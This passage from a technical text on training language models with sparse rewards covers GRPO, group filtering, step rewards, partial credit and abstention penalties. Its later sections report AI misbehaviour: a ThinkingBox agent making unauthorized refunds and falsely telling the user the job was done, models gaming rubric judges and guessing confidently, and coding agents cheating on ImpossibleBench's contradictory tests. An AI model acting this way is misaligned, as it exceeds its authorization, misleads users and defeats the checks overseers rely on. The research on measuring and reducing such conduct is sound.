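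More generally, if a fraction p of the group is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)), so a correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rarer. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 doesn't change these advantages, because the formula subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation.

If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero. The table shows how often this happens.

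| Model's success rate | All wrong in a group of 8 | In a group of 16 | In a group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Larger groups help when the model's success rate is 5%, but at 0.1% even a group of 64 answers is usually all wrong. In most of these all-wrong groups, some answers are better than others, but the reward scores them all the same.

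*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far too hard for the model, so every answer in every group was wrong, and the run could not have succeeded even with more time. According to the book, a flat reward is normal at the start of training. A developer can distinguish a normal slow start from a task that is too hard by counting the model's failures before training. A model with a 1% success rate would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so after 300 straight failures the true rate is probably below 1%.

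### Dropping groups without a signal

*DAPO* changes which groups of answers the model trains on and keeps the reward the same. The program samples 16 answers to each question, discards every group that is all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Otherwise, each batch would have fewer useful questions as the model learns, because the model would get all 16 answers right on more questions.

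The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, using problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Plain GRPO reached 30% accuracy. Four other changes, mostly to the treatment of long answers, raised this to 42%, and adding the filter then raised it to 50%. That was the largest gain of any single change, but the filter was added last, so part of its effect may depend on the earlier changes.

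The filter requires extra sampling. At a 1% success rate, 85% of groups of 16 are all wrong, so the program generates about 108 answers for each group it keeps. *DAPO* reports that training still reached the same accuracy sooner, and points out that the longest answers account for most of the generation time anyway.

Filtering also doesn't make hard questions more informative. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that with a fixed group size, hard questions will nearly always be discarded, which biases training toward questions of middling difficulty. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of questions that the model answers correctly 50% of the time and 1% of the time. With groups of 16, about 87% of each filtered batch would be the easier kind. The paper proposes varying the number of answers per question, and notes that developers can combine this with the filter. But the computation required rises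 quickly as questions get harder, because a model with a 1% success rate on a question needs 100 answers on average to get one right.

Other researchers try to get more from the correct answers a model does produce, so their methods still need at least one. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) amplifies the advantage of rare correct answers on hard questions, using fewer than 30 lines of code. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores questions that recently gave a strong signal and mixes them with new ones. This greatly reduced the number of uniform groups and raised accuracy faster, but the gains levelled off and ordinary training eventually caught up, so replay saved computing time without improving the final model.

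### Getting a signal from uniform groups

Generating a discarded group took as much computation as generating a useful one, so some researchers look for information in it besides the reward. *No Prompt Left Behind*, a method cited in *Where Groups Split* (2026), uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each next word, to set advantages in uniform groups. This kind of signal can change a model that keeps making the same mistake. However, eight wrong answers rule out only those eight, and the model's uncertainty cannot show which of the remaining answers is correct.

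*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) instead adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks unlikely words. The method sets the temperature for each question based on that question's history, so that the model gives more varied answers to questions that have stopped providing a training signal. The paper reports higher average accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks.

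Suppose a correct answer depends on one word, and the model gives that word a probability of 1% and a wrong alternative 99%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the right word's probability to 4.5%, and the chance that at least one answer in a group of eight contains it from 8% to 31%. But a higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely in the rest of the answer, and it helps little when the solution needs several unlikely words in a row.

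### Rewards for progress within an answer

A reward for each step could distinguish the near miss from the nonsense. One way to score a step is to have a model complete the answer many times from just before the step and from just after it, then compare how often the completions are correct. If 20% succeed from before the step and 60% from after it, the step earns +0.4. If the next step contains a mistake that makes success impossible, it earns −0.6. The two rewards sum to −0.2, which is the final result of 0 minus the initial success rate of 0.2. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate values cancel, but training can reinforce the good step and discourage only the bad one.

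In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested two methods of this kind. VinePPO completes the answers with the model being trained. Rewarding Progress, by Setlur and colleagues, uses a different model, called a prover, and adds the step rewards to the reward for the final answer.

The test task was to find a path from the centre of a graph to the tip of a given branch. The graph had ten branches of ten nodes each. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, never solved the task. Choosing a branch at random and tracing it correctly would succeed one time in ten, so the model probably had trouble tracing a branch as well as choosing the right one.

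Prakash and Buvanesh compared four methods:

- Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation
- VinePPO
- Rewarding Progress
- best-of-N training, which rewards the model for getting at least one of N answers right and so encourages varied attempts

All four finished with a success rate of zero. The two methods with step rewards took about five times as long per iteration, so Prakash and Buvanesh also trained them for about five times as long, without any success.

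VinePPO failed because its step rewards only spread the signal from the final result across the steps of an answer. If no completion ever succeeds, the estimated chance of success is 0 before and after every step, so every step's reward is 0. In the terms of shaping theory, the potential is zero everywhere.

A capable prover removes this obstacle because it can complete answers that the trained model cannot. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. With these provers, about 50% and 60% of the steps received nonzero rewards, but the trained model still never solved the task. Its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers differed too much from the model. A prover can often finish from a point where the weaker model would fail, so steps that help the prover may not help the model.

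Best-of-N training became unstable for another reason. Its updates grow as the failure rate approaches 100%, so the program made very large updates away from the wrong answers. As a result, the model produced longer and longer repetitions. Penalizing changes from the original model kept training stable but did not produce a correct answer.

Prakash and Buvanesh wrote their own versions of several methods because no official code was available, so errors in those versions could have contributed to the failures. A control experiment makes this less likely, because all four methods succeeded on graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. On these graphs, VinePPO's step rewards helped it learn in fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO.

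### Easier tasks and hints

Prakash and Buvanesh solved the problem by adding easier graphs to the training data, without changing the reward or the method. They mixed the hard graphs with an equal number that had five branches of five nodes. The model learned the easier graphs first and later began to solve the hard ones. The StarCraft II agents made similar progress when they faced easier opponents before harder ones.

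The choice of easier task mattered.

| Graphs added to the hard ones | Result on the hard graphs | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Solved | A search that carried over |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | Not solved | To check two branches and then answer |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | Not solved | To look up the answer in the list of connections |
| All three kinds | Solved | A search that carried over |

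In the two failures, the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved all the easy graphs and none of the hard ones. It checked two branches, which was enough for graphs with two branches but not for graphs with ten. Since it is hard to predict which easy tasks will teach a useful skill, Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including tasks of every available difficulty.

The experiment used one artificial task and one small model. Graphs can be any size, so it was easy to generate versions of intermediate difficulty. A developer training a model on unsolved bugs in a large program may not have such a range. The method also needs some tasks that the model can already solve.

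A hint, such as the first half of a solution, can make an individual question easier. If a hint raised the success rate from 0.1% to 20%, the share of groups of eight answers that are all wrong would fall from 99% to 17%. The developer would then have to withdraw the hints, because a model that can complete a half-written solution may still be unable to write one from the beginning. The graph experiment suggests a similar risk, that the model will learn to answer questions only when they come with hints.

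### Partial credit

Partial credit is a direct way to compare failed attempts. The reward could be the share of tests the program passes in a coding task, or the share of steps completed in a task that requires several tools. An attempt that completes three of five steps would then earn 0.6 instead of 0.

Unlike the step rewards in VinePPO, partial credit works even if no attempt ever succeeds. But like other lasting bonuses, it has a drawback. At full weight, definitely completing four of five steps is worth more than a 70% chance of completing all five and a 30% chance of earning nothing. At a hundredth of that weight, the model should take the gamble whenever its chance of completing all five exceeds 0.8%.

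GRPO complicates this remedy because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the answers differ only in a small bonus, this division makes the advantages as large as a large bonus would. The table gives the advantages for two groups of eight attempts. In both groups, one failed attempt completes three of five steps.

| Attempt | Result only | Partial credit at 1% weight | Partial credit at full weight |
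|---|---|---|---|
| **Group with one success** | | | |
| The success | +2.65 | +2.65 | +2.22 |
| Three of five steps | −0.38 | −0.36 | +1.11 |
| Each of six attempts with no steps | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.55 |
| **Group with no success** | | | |
| Three of five steps | 0 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Each of seven attempts with no steps | 0 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

When a group contains a success, giving the partial score a weight of 1% barely affects training, while giving it full weight reinforces a failed attempt. When every attempt fails, the weight makes no difference, and training reinforces the near miss as strongly as it would a real success. The small bonus therefore isn't lost in the noise, and the effect is close to a strict ordering in which the bonus counts only if the results are equal. But any flaw in the partial score also has its full effect in these groups, which contain no success to correct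 it. Dr. GRPO would keep the small bonus small because it does not divide by the standard deviation.

In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) used partial credit to train the language model Qwen2.5-14B to work with calendars, databases and other tools. Each of 3,000 training tasks came with a rubric, a list of things a good attempt should do. Another language model judged whether the attempt met each item, and the reward was the share of essential items met.

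On MCP Atlas, a benchmark for tool use, the average share of steps completed rose from 23.5% to 30.4%, and the share of tasks that passed at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. With so few passes at the start, an all-or-nothing reward would have left many groups without a signal. But Dumitru and colleagues published no comparison with such a reward, and they also credit the quality of the data and several practical adjustments, so the results do not show how much the partial credit contributed.

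Models can also game rubrics. The research group Scale Labs reported in September 2026 that the judge's scores can keep rising during training while the true quality of the answers falls. Its proposed fix, rubric dropout, is named after a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training.

Checks on the final answer are usually harder to game than a judge's opinion of the steps, because a wrong number is wrong however well the model presents it. In the graph experiment, the step rewards came from completions that a program checked. They failed because the model didn't learn from them, and there was no sign that it gamed them. Rubrics for tool use are easier to game, since a judge has to decide from the record whether a step counts.

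### From mathematics to database queries

Most of the evidence for filtering comes from mathematics, where a program can compare the final number with the known answer. Text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question into a query in the database language SQL, looks similar because a program can run the query and compare its output with that of a reference query.

FriendliAI's *slmsql grpo v2*, a model card for a small text-to-SQL model, describes a test of filtering on this task. Before training, the model failed every attempt on 502 questions, succeeded on every attempt on 184, and had mixed results on 494. Its developer then trained it on the 494 mixed questions. The share of uniform groups fell to between 5% and 20%, and the model received a learning signal at every step, but its accuracy did not improve.

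The card concludes that GRPO with an outcome-only reward brings almost no gain on this task. One developer's experiment is weak support for such a general claim, and the model had already had two rounds of training on example queries, which may have left less room for improvement. Still, the experiment shows that removing uniform groups is not always enough.

The reward itself may be flawed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* that two queries can return the same output without meaning the same thing. For example, a query for customers who ordered in 2025 could leave out the year and still pass if the test database contained no orders from other years. Training would then reinforce a wrong answer, and no change to how training handles all-wrong groups would prevent this. Zhu and colleagues reshaped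 the reward and had experts verify the training questions. They report accuracy above the human level on a standard benchmark.

*Think2SQL* compared rewards on Qwen3 models. A reward that gave graded credit based on running the query clearly outperformed one that only marked the answer right or wrong. The benefit depended on the model's size and the method of scaling advantages, so a developer cannot assume that a reward tuned on one model will suit a larger one.

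A larger model usually succeeds more often, so fewer of its groups are all wrong and need repair. Harder questions bring the problem back. Prakash and Buvanesh expect their results to hold for larger models on harder graphs, but they tested only a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The published experiments mostly differ from one another in model, task and repair all at once. The filter's eight-point gain came from a 32-billion-parameter model doing mathematics, and its failure came from a small model writing queries, so either model size or the task could explain the different results.

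### Discounting over many turns

Agents that use tools or play games act over many turns, and a single advantage for the whole attempt gives little information about which turns mattered. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on text-based tasks, including games, mathematics and programming. GRPO did reasonably well on single-turn questions but fell short in a number-guessing game and in Sudoku, where it gave every turn of an attempt the same advantage.

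Applying GRPO to a whole attempt also rules out discounting, because the method treats the attempt as a single action. An agent then has no reason to solve a task quickly. Liu and colleagues used a method that allows discounting to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters to guess a number from 1 to 50, telling it whether the number was higher or lower. Stronger discounting led to fewer turns and pushed the agent toward binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess. The ideal is about 5.6 turns, according to the paper.

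Discounting helped here because the agent could already win. Failures that score 0 would stay tied, as in games.

The method in *GEM* also treats all-wrong groups differently, comparing each result with the whole batch of attempts instead of with other attempts at the same task. Suppose that 30% of all attempts in a batch succeed and that each takes one turn. A failed attempt then has an advantage of −0.65, even if every attempt at that task failed. Training discourages all of these failures equally because the results don't show which came closest to success. Liu and colleagues found that this method matched or beat GRPO in all eight environments they tested, though they did not examine all-wrong groups separately.

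### ThinkingBox and the final state of the records

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test environment in which agents handle office tasks such as refunds, insurance claims and requests for computer access. The agent talks to a simulated user and changes records in a database. Its only reward comes at the end, when a program runs a set of checks on the records, scores each 1 or 0, and multiplies the scores. The agent earns 1 only if every required change is present and nothing else has changed. The individual checks could serve as partial credit.

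Kundu and Milletari (2026) report in *ThinkingBox* that Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B with this all-or-nothing reward. After 50 steps, the model completed 107 of 507 test tasks on all 20 attempts, up from 38.

According to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, Microsoft used GRPO on 187 tasks. It selected them by running the original model several times on each task and keeping only those with both successes and failures. This is the same idea as the filter for mathematics questions, applied once before training. The results on the test tasks were as follows.

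| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks completed on all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks completed at least once | 453 | 446 |
| Tasks never completed | 54 | 61 |

Training made the model more reliable on tasks it could sometimes do, but did not help it do those it always failed. The loss of seven tasks is small enough to be due to chance. PyTorchKR links this pattern to earlier research, which found that models trained this way do better on a single attempt, while the original models solve more problems when both get many attempts. One explanation in Microsoft's account is that training concentrates probability on approaches that work repeatedly, so some rarer successful approaches disappear. Selecting tasks with mixed results would make this outcome more likely, because the model never trains on tasks it cannot do.

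Sources disagree on how far the improvement carries over. Microsoft's post says the test tasks come from different domains than the training tasks, but the notes accompanying the code say both come from the same domains. The training tasks are not public, so outsiders cannot check.

In one hotel booking task, training with the reward changed how the agent handled failure. A traveller asked to change a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which required a manager's approval under company policy. In 15 of 20 attempts before training, the agent changed the booking without approval, issued a refund and told the traveller that everything was done. After training, it left the booking and payments alone in all 20 attempts, and every record was correct in 19.

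The agent learned restraint here because completing the task required it. In the one remaining failure, it left the booking and payments untouched but got some other record wrong. The program would have scored that attempt 0, the same as an unauthorized refund. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts in ThinkingBox ended normally after the agent had already changed records, so giving harmless and harmful failures the same score matters in practice.

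## Language models: guessing, admitting failure and cheating

In ThinkingBox, an agent that failed harmlessly earned the same 0 as one that issued an unauthorized refund. Similarly, when models are rewarded for answering questions, a wrong answer and "I don't know" usually both earn 0, although a confident wrong answer can do the user far more harm. Because a guess usually has some chance of being right, a win-only reward favours guessing over saying "I don't know". It also favours cheating over honest failure if an agent can fool the program that checks its work.

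### Why guessing pays

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, an error known as hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the models to students in an exam that gives no credit for a blank. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being correct, answering is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

and "I don't know" is worth 0. Guessing is better for any p above zero. A birthday picked at random is right about one time in 365, which still beats admitting ignorance.

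Such a guess resembles move C in the earlier example, the trap that leaves a losing player no worse off if it fails. Taking that chance is good play in Go, where a loss has no consequences beyond the result, but a user may act on a wrong answer about a medicine.

Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also checked ten widely used benchmarks. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a graded scale, on which "I don't know" may still score below a partly false answer. Developers who compete on these benchmarks therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess.

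Group-relative training adds to the pressure to guess. Suppose only correct answers earn a reward, and a group of eight answers contains one correct answer, six wrong ones and one "I don't know". The other seven answers all have an advantage of −0.38, so training discourages the admission as strongly as the errors. Over many questions, training favors guessing because some guesses are correct and earn a reward.

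### A penalty that sets the threshold

To make abstaining worthwhile, Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0, so a model should answer only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The table shows what happens when a model has 60% confidence in an answer.

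| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two-thirds.)

They want the test instructions to state the penalty, as some school and university entrance exams do. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains and one that often guesses can each score best under some threshold, and nobody can say which is better overall. With a stated penalty, one model could adjust to each threshold. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps this proposal and calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations in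 its abstract.

The penalty distinguishes wrong answers from admissions of ignorance, but it is the same for every wrong answer, whether a wrong dose or a misspelled street name. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another way to rank failures is to make the model state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward is

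c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |

If an answer is correct with probability p and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, the reward is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence accurately. The reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. In theory, this tie-breaker therefore doesn't reduce the number of correct answers, whereas most of those in the earlier games could make an agent win less often.

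The correctness term is necessary because, with the squared error alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only accurate confidence, risked teaching models to do this.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other data sets. In the results below, calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were correct.

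| | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other data sets | Calibration error, other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Win-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After win-only training, the model was about as overconfident as it could be. Its calibration error in the table is 0.37, the same as that of a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims 100% confidence. The trained model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The confidence reward nearly removed the calibration error on questions like those in training and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On the other data sets, the error was still large, at 0.21.

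Training on mathematics gave a similar result. Accuracy was 72.7% with the confidence reward and 72.9% without it, while calibration error was 0.10 with it and 0.26 without. A variant first trained on written examples of how to analyse uncertainty was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%, from 47.8% before any training. Damani and colleagues suspect that training on the examples made the model lose other skills.

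A model trained this way still gives wrong answers, and the user has to notice the low confidence score beside them. It may also state high confidence in several answers that contradict each other.

### Ranking "I don't know" above a wrong answer

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

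Under group-relative training, the effect on "I don't know" depends on the other answers in the group. Training reinforces the admission if more of them are wrong than correct, because the group's mean reward is then negative, and discourages it if more are correct. A group of seven wrong answers and one "I don't know" would provide no training signal under a win-only reward. When wrong answers are penalized, the model learns to abstain from such a group, because the admission has an advantage of +2.65, as large as that of a lone correct answer under a win-only reward.

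Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives the results for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with access to retrieved documents. The last two columns show averages across the three sets not used in training.

| | Correct, CRAG | Wrong, CRAG | Correct, other sets | Wrong, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 34.0% | 57.6% |
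| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 49.5% | 50.4% |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 40.3% | 18.6% |

On CRAG, the three-level reward halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. On the unfamiliar sets, it lowered accuracy by about 9 points and wrong answers by about 32 points. A user would benefit from this second change if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 0.3 times the benefit of a correct one. The main score in *TruthRL* is correct answers minus wrong answers. The training reward uses the same formula, so the separate figures are more informative than that score.

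The model also improved slightly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike its training questions. It answered 84.6% correctly and 12.7% wrongly, compared with 83.0% and 16.3% before training.

An alternative method, R-Tuning, did much worse on the same problems. It trains a model to say "I don't know" to every question that it failed to answer correctly in 256 attempts. The original model could solve most of the GSM8K problems, but after this training it declined 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%.

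### Changing only the penalty

These comparisons suggest that the reward causes much of the guessing, but a stricter test would change only the penalty for a wrong answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) came close to this in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The copies differed only in the penalty for a wrong answer, apart from small adjustments for the copy with no penalty.

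| Penalty | Confidence needed to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | About 15% wrong, almost no abstaining |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 50%, 67% or 83% | Under 2% wrong; declined 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | 91% | Under 1% wrong, with most hard puzzles declined |
| 20 | 95% | Declined every puzzle |

About 80 steps into training, the copy with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 it had recovered and declined only 10% of them, but the copy with a penalty of 20 never did recover.

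The lack of a learning signal probably explains the difference. At 80% accuracy and a penalty of 20, answering scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2, so a model that is still learning does better by declining everything. Once all the responses in a group are "I don't know", there are no differences in reward to learn from, so the model keeps declining even when its answers have become good enough. A developer could avoid this by starting with a small penalty and raising it as accuracy improves, though Mohamadi and colleagues used fixed penalties for these copies.

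With a larger model on competition mathematics, the tradeoff between wrong answers and declined problems was more gradual. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model went from answering nearly every problem to declining 34% of them. A penalty of 1 gave a better balance, with wrong answers falling to 6.25% and the model still solving 87.6% of the problems.

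Changing the reward for abstaining has similar effects. When Wei and colleagues raised it from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5, the share of CRAG questions that the model declined rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then to 33.7%. Wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then to 15.8%. The last increase reduced wrong answers by 3.6 percentage points and correct answers by about 6.

Models differ in how sharply a reward for abstaining changes their behavior. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), one small model never abstained on medical multiple-choice questions when the reward was −0.5, but declined all of them when it was 0.3. Another model declined 41% at 0.3. The rewards had little effect on open-ended questions, because the untrained model so rarely wrote "I don't know" that training had nothing to reinforce.

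*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a self-adjusting reward for declining to answer. An earlier version of the model estimates the chance p of answering each question correctly, and declining earns 1 − p, so the model benefits from declining only when it would probably get the question wrong. If it declines too many questions in a batch, the program lowers this reward.

### Other causes of guessing

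The reward is only one cause of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination begins in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text before any reward applies. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, their analysis predicts that the model will invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. On this view, later training fails to remove a problem that began in pretraining.

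Damani and colleagues' results fit that account. Their model was badly overconfident before any reinforcement learning, with a calibration error of 0.40 on unfamiliar tasks. Win-only training increased that error to just 0.46.

The choice of training questions also affects how often a model refuses to answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement learning could cut a model's refusals of unanswerable problems by more than 80%. When unanswerable mathematics problems made up 10% of the training data, the model largely went back to refusing them and lost little accuracy on solvable ones. A win-only reward can teach this because the correct response to an unanswerable problem is to say that it has no answer. The same reward doesn't teach a model to admit that it doesn't know the answer to an answerable question.

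Instructions alone have had less effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and invited them to abstain. Even when the penalty was 100 points, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. A model with those results averages below −9 points per question, while abstaining every time would score 0. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond better.

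Damani and colleagues tested the effects of the prompt and the reward separately. Asking the model trained with a win-only reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing that analysis from the model trained with the confidence reward raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore accounted for most of the improvement in calibration.

This evidence complicates the plan to state the penalty in each test, since a model has to learn to use that information. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, the code page for the 2026 article, describes a test of four already trained models on 4,326 factual questions under different instructions about abstaining, so only the evaluation varied. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model to follow whatever penalty its prompt stated, it reacted only weakly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right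 for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also aims to train models to follow a stated penalty, because a model trained on one fixed penalty suits only one level of risk. The paper reports finer control over when a model answers, with little loss of general ability.

Language models still often guess without saying so. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so readers can't rely on hedging to find the errors.

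### Tasks with no honest solution

A coding agent usually can't pass a test by guessing, but it may be able to pass without doing the task. If the reward depends on the tests, the agent gets 0 for failing honestly and 1 for cheating successfully.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often models cheat when they cannot succeed honestly. They used two existing benchmarks, one of short programming problems and one of repairs to real software. They made the tests contradict the written instructions, either by changing one expected result or by adding a test that conflicted with another, so a correct program would fail. The prompt told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant the model had cheated.

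GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software repairs with one changed result and on 54% of those with conflicting tests. It cheated on 2.9% of the short problems with one changed result. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) leaves out 54 of the 348 software repairs with one changed result and 66 of the 348 with conflicting tests, because the alterations had broken the test files. A model's behaviour on a broken file is weak evidence of whether it would cheat on a working one, so the original rates may be somewhat inaccurate.

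Cheating also makes a model's ability hard to measure. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up, and the estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

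| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating as failure but did not consider any of the three figures robust. The record of a cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly.

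### What changes the cheating rate

Zhong and colleagues varied the conditions under which finished models worked. The table shows results for tasks with conflicting tests.

| Change | Model and task | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, software repairs | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, software repairs | 55% | 50% |
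| Option to stop and report a faulty task | GPT-5, software repairs | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and report a faulty task | o3, software repairs | 49% | 12% |
| No repeated submissions | Average of all models, software repairs | 38% | 33% |

These results support the view that prompts cause some of the cheating, though much less on the larger tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) found a similarly small effect of prompting on machine-learning tasks that contain optional shortcuts. Seven agents cheated on these tasks at rates from 20.8% to 76.1%. An instruction to produce valid results lowered the average rate by about 6 percentage points, though one model cheated more with the instruction.

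Letting the model report a faulty task reduced cheating much more in the two OpenAI models than in Claude Opus 4.1. Reporting ended the attempt, so the model also had fewer chances to cheat. That is unlikely to explain most of the drop, since removing repeated submissions lowered cheating by only 5 points on average.

Restricting access to the tests also helped. When the models could not see the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but they solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored performance on those tasks and stopped one kind of cheating, but not the others.

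It is less clear whether failure itself leads models to cheat. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that more models tend to cheat on tasks at the edge of what they can solve. *Breaking Bad* (2026) examines a pattern in a model's internal activity that is associated with a task going badly. In 85% of the records that contained cheating, this pattern was stronger just before the cheating than 10 to 20 turns earlier. But 73% of the records without cheating reached the same level at some point, so a model in that state usually continued without cheating. In *BAITBENCH*, cheating was much rarer on a task whose data held no signal to learn from (16.3%) than on tasks where information had leaked into the data (up to 82.5%). Differences in the shortcuts between those tasks may explain the gap, but the result doesn't suggest that hopeless tasks always produce the most cheating.

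Weak checking explains some of the differences between models and benchmarks. According to *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), the share of passing results that broke the rules generally rose from one model release to the next, until it fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The paper cautions that these rates also depend on how many opportunities to break the rules each task and its checker leave open.

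None of this evidence isolates the effect of the training reward. The largest follow-up, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on ImpossibleBench problems. The agents came from six models that were already trained, so the experiments can identify effects of the agents' circumstances but not of the rewards used in training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* does change the training, but it rewards misbehaviour during reinforcement learning, whereas a win-only reward depends only on the result. A closer test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, penalize some of them for cheating or reward them for reporting a faulty task, and compare the copies on ImpossibleBench.

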